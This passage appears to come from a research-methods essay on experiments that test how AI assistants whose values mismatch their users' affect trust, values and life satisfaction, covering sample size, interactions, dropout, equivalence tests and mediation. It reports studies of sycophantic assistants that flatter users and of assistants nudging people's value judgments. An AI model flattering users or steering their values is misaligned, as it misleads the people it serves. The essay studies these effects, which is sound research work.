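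The challenging AI had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning. Compared with people in the sycophantic arm, its users felt less understood and less certain of their views. They also found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterward and were less inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, people in the sycophantic and neutral arms came to feel slightly more understood by the AI, but the researchers report no such rise in the challenging arm.

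Although people found three weeks of being challenged less pleasant than three weeks of agreement, the trial found no difference in emotional well-being between the sycophantic AI and either of the others. The planned comparisons were all with the sycophantic AI, however, so the results don't establish whether being challenged is better or worse than having no AI at all. The challenging AI also had no stable priorities, like any AI told to contradict everyone, so the trial tested disagreement without a mismatch in values.

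People kept using the challenging AI, which is encouraging for future studies of mismatch. Across the AI arms, 84.3 per cent completed all 12 conversations, helped by a $10 bonus. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their test (χ² = 2.05, *p* = 0.36) fits a comparison of three groups, so it probably covers only the AI arms. In the arm without AI, 90 per cent completed the study. If the arms were about the same size, chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the figures aren't directly comparable because people without an AI only had to answer two surveys, while people in the AI arms counted as dropouts if they missed a single conversation.

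The researchers analysed people in their assigned groups, using whatever answers each person gave. Their method assumes that people who stopped answering would have ended up much like similar people who continued. That assumption would fail if, for example, the challenging AI drove away the people it upset most and this couldn't be predicted from their earlier answers.

Outside an experiment, people can switch to a different AI. In another of the five experiments, 500 people talked briefly with each kind of AI without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent then chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A long trial that assigns people a mismatched assistant therefore shows what happens when they stay with it, which many might not do if they could choose.

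### Value influence in ordinary conversations

Anthropic looked for influence on users' values in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). One risk it studied was "value judgment distortion," in which a person's judgments drift away from the values they actually hold. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the woman's case, someone deciding whether to leave a job starts to put titles and pay ahead of creative fulfilment, though they wouldn't normally do so.

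The researchers couldn't observe people's values, so they measured the potential for those values to change. After a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how far users handed their moral judgments to the AI. It rated the potential as severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70.

These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still confuse mild cases with moderate ones. The ratings also depend mainly on what the user does. A case is severe when someone systematically relies on the AI to tell right from wrong. The woman's assistant brings up the management course without being asked, but she makes up her own mind, so her conversations would probably count as mild at most.

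Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues put the rate at about 8 per cent, and a chart in Anthropic's report puts it at about 9.5 per cent. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, the most common subject. An average over all conversations therefore understates how often this potential arises for someone who talks about her family every evening.

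A rate per conversation can't be converted into a rate per person either, because the same people probably account for many of the cases. Anthropic reports that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal decisions. If every conversation instead had an independent 1 in 70 chance of showing mild potential, 58 per cent of people would have at least one such conversation in 60, so the real share is probably smaller.

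The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found some for beliefs and actions, such as users who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, but none for value judgments. The lack of such signs is only weak evidence that people's values didn't change, because the method could detect a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted new priorities would have nothing to regret.

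Even a perfect count of changed values wouldn't show that Claude caused the changes. A man who asks whether his partner is "toxic" may already be preparing to leave, and he might have reached the same judgment after talking to a friend, or without talking to anyone. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distortion among users who seemed vulnerable. Their vulnerability could make them easier to influence, but the crisis behind it could also lead them both to ask for moral verdicts and to rethink their lives.

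Trends over time have the same weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but different people may also have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

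Researchers planning an experiment need to know how often a subject comes up when nobody has assigned it, and they can still estimate this from records of ordinary use. If family and career conflicted in one in ten of people's everyday conversations with an assistant, researchers could expect about six such conversations in 60 evenings. They could then decide whether that was enough or whether to assign some of the topics.

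## Setting the sample size and analysing the results

To predict how the family-first woman would be affected, researchers need to study people like her and people with the opposite priorities, with enough of each to detect a small effect. In this invented design, they screen volunteers with the values questionnaire and recruit 800 who put family first and 800 who put achievement first. Everyone answers the questionnaire again a week or two later, and these second answers are the baseline. A computer randomly assigns a quarter of each group to each of four conditions: an assistant that favours achievement, one that favours family, a neutral one, or no AI.

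The experiment has 1,600 participants, with 400 in each arm. In the two arms whose assistants take a side, a total of 400 people have an assistant that shares their priorities and 400 have one that doesn't. Participants with an assistant talk with it five evenings a week for six weeks, and two of each week's conversations are on a set topic. All participants answer surveys before the first conversation, after three weeks, after six weeks and a month after that.

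| Outcome | Main comparison | What the arm without AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Values (importance of achievement minus importance of benevolence) | Achievement-minded against family-minded assistant, within each user type | Whether either assistant moved people from where they would have been anyway |
| Trust in the assigned assistant | Mismatched against matched users | Nothing, because these people have no assistant to rate |
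| Life satisfaction | Mismatched against matched users | Whether people are better or worse off than without an assistant |

Participants cannot rate an assistant they have not used, so the first survey measures their trust in AI assistants in general. The neutral arm helps show whether a gap in trust comes from the matched or the mismatched assistant.

### How many people each arm needs

An experiment will usually detect an effect that is at least 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the arms. A result needs 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The other 0.84 is a margin that lets 80 per cent of such experiments reach significance despite chance, and statisticians call that percentage the power. With *n* people per arm, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and therefore

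*n* per arm = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Halving the effect a study is designed to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for each person's baseline score, because much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that existed before the experiment. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between baseline and final scores. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which cuts the sample by about half.

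| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per arm, no adjustment | Baseline correlation 0.5 | Baseline correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 290 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 10,200 | 6,900 |

Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 on social satisfaction after three weeks with a sycophantic AI. Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 in the eight-week trial by Kalla and colleagues, and few research teams could afford a sample large enough to detect an effect that small.

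A correlation of 0.7 between surveys may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations from 20 health trials. These averaged 0.50 and were lower when the surveys were further apart. If researchers plan for 0.7, recruit 200 people per arm and then find a correlation of 0.5, their power to detect an effect of 0.2 falls from 80 to about 64 per cent. They should also estimate the correlation separately for each user type. Combining the types would exaggerate it, because family-first people score lower on achievement than achievement-first people in both surveys.

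Trust in the assigned assistant has no true baseline, so the design needs roughly the full 390 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.2 on it, which is why we chose 400. For values, with a correlation of 0.7 between baseline and later scores, 400 people per arm could be enough to detect an effect of 0.14.

The survey a month later is much less likely to detect an effect. If an effect on values of 0.2 faded as quickly as the opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 40 per cent of it, or 0.08, would remain. This design would have about a one in three chance of detecting that. Researchers who care most about lasting change need about six times as many people for that survey as for the one at the end of the conversations.

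Researchers must also recruit extra people to allow for dropout. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91 per cent of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end. At that rate, about 1,750 recruits would leave 1,600. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 recruits in Fang and colleagues' trial remained. At that rate, the mismatch experiment would need more than 4,100 recruits. Fang and colleagues' trial also had nine conditions, with about 109 of the remaining people in each, so without baseline adjustment a comparison of any two conditions could reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 or larger.

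### Comparing final scores

The main analysis is a regression that predicts each person's final score from their assigned arm and their baseline:

final score = constant + effect of the arm + *b* × baseline score

The analysis keeps everyone in the arm the computer assigned them to, however many conversations they skipped, and adjusts for starting scores. Suppose the achievement-minded arm ends 0.2 points higher on achievement than the family-minded arm, but by chance it also started 0.1 points higher. If each extra point at the start predicts 0.7 extra points at the end (*b* = 0.7), the starting difference accounts for 0.07 of the gap, and the estimated effect is 0.13 points.

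Subtracting the baseline from the final score assumes that any baseline difference would have lasted in full, which regression to the mean makes unlikely. It is also less precise. By Walters and colleagues' formulas, analysing change scores requires as many people as ignoring the baseline when the correlation between baseline and final scores is 0.5, and more when the correlation is lower. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, regressed final opinions on the assigned condition and the earlier opinion, and let the effect of each condition vary with that earlier opinion.

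### Mismatch as an interaction

A mismatch depends on both the assistant and the user, so its effect on trust appears in a regression as an interaction, meaning that the assistant's effect differs between types of user. These invented results show how this works and why values need to be analysed differently.

| User type | Assistant | Trust (0 to 100) | Achievement minus benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
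| Family-first | Family-minded | 66 | −2.2 |
| Family-first | Achievement-minded | 58 | −2.0 |
| Achievement-first | Family-minded | 62 | +0.8 |
| Achievement-first | Achievement-minded | 66 | +1.0 |

Switching from the family-minded to the achievement-minded assistant lowers trust by 8 points among family-first users and raises it by 4 among achievement-first users. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, 4 − (−8) = 12 points. The matched and mismatched averages differ by half that, 6 points.

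The same test would miss the change in values. Both user types score 0.2 points higher with the achievement-minded assistant than with the family-minded one, so the interaction is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Yet compared with the matched assistant, the mismatched one moves each type toward the assistant's priorities, raising the score of family-first people and lowering that of achievement-first people. These changes cancel out when researchers average the mismatched users together. To detect the effect, researchers should compare the two assistants within each user type and then average the two differences.

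### Why subgroup differences need more people

Researchers will probably also want to know whether a mismatch affects family-first people more than achievement-first people, which takes far more data. Estimating the average effect of a mismatch means comparing two halves of the *N* people, which gives a standard error of 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation. Estimating the difference between the effects in two subgroups means combining four averages, each from a quarter of the people, which gives a standard error of 4σ/√*N*. Because this is twice as large, detecting a difference as big as the average effect takes four times the sample.

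| Effect in the two subgroups | Average effect | Difference between subgroups | Sample needed for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | The same as for the average effect |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 times as large |
| 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 times as large |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, treats the last row as the typical case. An experiment with 80 per cent power to detect the average effect would have only 10 per cent power to detect that difference. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large. Consistent with this, Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, cite an analysis of 131 replication attempts in which 8 of 41 interaction findings held up, compared with 48 of 90 other findings.

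The effect of mismatch on trust is also an interaction, but it doesn't need the larger sample because it is a crossover, meaning that the better condition for one group is the worse one for the other. Schweizer and Köppel explain that a crossover is easier to detect than an effect that only weakens from one group to the next. In the invented results, each user type trusts the matching assistant more, and all 800 people contribute to the estimate of 6 points.

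Even with a large sample, the subgroup result for trust would be ambiguous. A mismatch lowers trust by 8 points among family-first users and by 4 among achievement-first users. The family-minded assistant also has a higher average trust score across both types of user, 64 compared with 62 for the achievement-minded one. These are the same fact expressed in two ways, so we can't tell from the data whether family-first people mind a mismatch more or everyone finds the family-minded assistant a little more trustworthy.

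Testing each subgroup separately does not reliably show whether a treatment's effect differs between them. *p value variability and subgroup testing* gives the example of a treatment that works equally well in men and women, tested in an experiment with 80 per cent power overall. With half the sample, the test for each sex has only about 50 per cent power, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the result will be significant in one sex and not in the other.

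### Testing several outcomes

If an assistant has no effect on values, trust or life satisfaction, three independent tests at the 5 per cent level still have a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one false finding. If researchers test each outcome at three points in time, the chance rises to 37 per cent, assuming all nine tests are independent.

Kirk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of significant findings that are false. With three outcomes, researchers put the p-values in order and compare the smallest with 0.0167, the next with 0.033 and the largest with 0.05. They find the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and count it and every smaller one as significant. If the p-values are 0.012 for trust, 0.030 for values and 0.20 for life satisfaction, the results for trust and values are significant. Under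 the stricter Bonferroni correction, which holds every outcome to 0.0167, only the trust result would be significant. Planning for that threshold would require about a third more people.

A correction for multiple testing depends on which tests researchers include. Kirk and colleagues grouped outcomes that tested the same prediction, such as likeability, engagingness and helpfulness. They later changed their preregistered groups, but found the same pattern when they reran the analysis with the original ones. For the mismatch experiment, researchers could reasonably correct across the three outcomes at six weeks and label everything else exploratory.

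### Allowing for missing participants

Suppose 95 per cent of matched users answer the final survey but only 90 per cent of mismatched users do. Among those who answer, life satisfaction is 0.20 standard deviations lower in the mismatched group. Including the people who didn't answer might have changed that result.

The most cautious approach is to fill in the worst and then the best possible answers for everyone missing. Scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale span 30 points, so the 10 per cent missing from the mismatched group could move its average by up to 3 points. The resulting range is too wide to be useful.

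Trimming bounds are narrower. They assume that a mismatch can make people drop out but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. About 5 per cent of the matched users who answered (5/95) would then have dropped out with a mismatched assistant. Researchers don't know who these people are, so they calculate the difference twice, once without the most satisfied 5 per cent of matched users and once without the least satisfied 5 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the matched average by about 0.11 standard deviations. The effect on people who would have answered with either assistant is then between −0.31 and −0.09, before allowing for sampling error.

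In this example, a mismatch still appears to lower life satisfaction, but the five-point gap in dropout adds uncertainty that is larger than many of the effects in this field. As a check, Kirk and colleagues also used weighting, which gives more weight to participants who resemble those who left. It can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

### No meaningful effect or too little data

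A non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small to detect an effect that matters. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to tell these apart. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true effect is above −0.2 and one for whether it is below +0.2. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between those bounds.

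These invented results for life satisfaction assume a baseline correlation of 0.7.

| People per arm | Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No effect large enough to matter |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 | A real effect that may matter |
| 50 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 | Too little data |

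The top and bottom rows have the same estimate, and neither result would be significant in a conventional test. Only the larger study justifies concluding that a mismatch makes no meaningful difference. Lakens calculates that, without baseline adjustment, researchers need 429 people per arm to rule out effects of 0.2 with 80 per cent power, and 1,713 to rule out effects of 0.1, assuming that the true effect is zero.

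Choosing the bound is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a bound for back pain of 9 points on a 100-point scale, the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. A bound based on what people notice could work for life satisfaction but would work badly for values, because people often don't notice when their answers shift, as most of Li and colleagues' participants didn't. A better bound for values might be the smallest difference that is associated with different choices in dilemmas about family and work. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.10 because its researchers could find no substantive basis for a bound. Using such a number is acceptable if researchers admit that it has no substantive basis and fix it in advance.

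Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, would easily pass a test with a bound of 0.10. For Kalla and colleagues' estimate of 0.034, the 90 per cent interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 if their three arms were equal in size and the baseline correlation was 0.7. This would rule out an effect of 0.10 but not one of 0.05.

Some researchers instead use Bayes factors, which compare how well "no difference" and a specified alternative predict the data. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and the researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The Bayes factor favoured "no difference" from the warning by 6.5 to 1. But the 95 per cent interval was still consistent with the warning reducing the AI's effect of roughly 11 points by about 6. Readers also need the interval because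 a Bayes factor can favour "no difference" while a sizeable difference remains possible.

### Testing whether trust carries the effect on values

If mismatched users trust their assistant less and also adopt few of its values, distrust may have protected them. Researchers usually test this with a mediation regression, which predicts the change in values from both the assigned arm and trust. They then multiply the effect of the arm on trust by the estimated effect of trust on values.

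The result can be entirely wrong even in a randomised experiment. Suppose trust has no effect on anyone's values, but half of the people in each arm are easygoing. Because they go along with most things, they rate the assistant 20 points higher on trust than the others do and move 0.2 points further toward its values. The regression will still estimate that each point of trust adds 0.01 points of movement. If a mismatch lowers trust by 6 points, the estimated effect of that distrust will be a 0.06-point reduction in movement, although the true effect is zero.

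Random assignment makes the arms comparable, but people who trust their assistant may still differ in other ways from people who don't. The regression works only if researchers have accounted for everything that affects both trust and values. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) says this assumption can't be checked in its own example, a study of whether confidence in looking for work explained the effect of a programme for job seekers. Measuring trust in week three and values in week six would make it less likely that the change in values came first, but easygoing people would still score higher on both.

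*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result depends on the assumption. For the mismatch experiment, researchers could calculate how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to affect both trust and values to fully account for the apparent role of trust. If a weak influence would be enough, the mediation result is poor evidence that trust plays a role.

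*Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (2011) proposes a different method, which uses baseline traits that predict whose trust will respond most to the assignment. The method relies on a different assumption, that those traits don't change how the assistant affects values in any other way. General suspicion of AI would predict people's trust well, but it might also violate this assumption by making them argue back.

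A more convincing test would change trust directly, for example by making the assistant error-prone for a random half of the people in each arm and checking whether those people's values move less toward the assistant's. This test is still imperfect, because mistakes might also make people use the assistant less. If the researchers want to know whether lower trust changes the effect of the assistant's values, they need to test for another interaction, which may require several times as many people.

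### Questions for judging a published study

Readers can often find the most serious faults in a study's abstract, its methods section or its main results table.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers measure the difference in values? | The paper quotes the AI's instructions but reports no ratings of its actual replies or of users' values |
| Did similar people use the different AIs? | Everyone used the same AI, and the paper compares users who agreed with it and users who didn't |
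| Does the control isolate the AI's values? | The control group chatted about pets or received far fewer facts |
| Is the outcome really a value? | The title mentions values, but participants rated one policy or one act |
| Is the effect a difference between arms? | The main result is a change "from before to after" in one group |
| Did the change last? | The last survey came straight after a conversation |
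| Could dropout explain the result? | The paper describes only people who finished, or gives no dropout figures for each arm |
| Does the effect really differ between groups? | It was "significant for liberals but not for conservatives," with no test of the difference |
| Did the researchers report every planned outcome? | The preregistration lists outcomes that the paper never mentions |
| Does "no effect" mean a negligible effect? | The only evidence is a p-value above 0.05, with no interval or smallest effect of interest |
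| Did trust cause the change in values? | The paper says the effect worked "through trust," but the researchers only measured trust |
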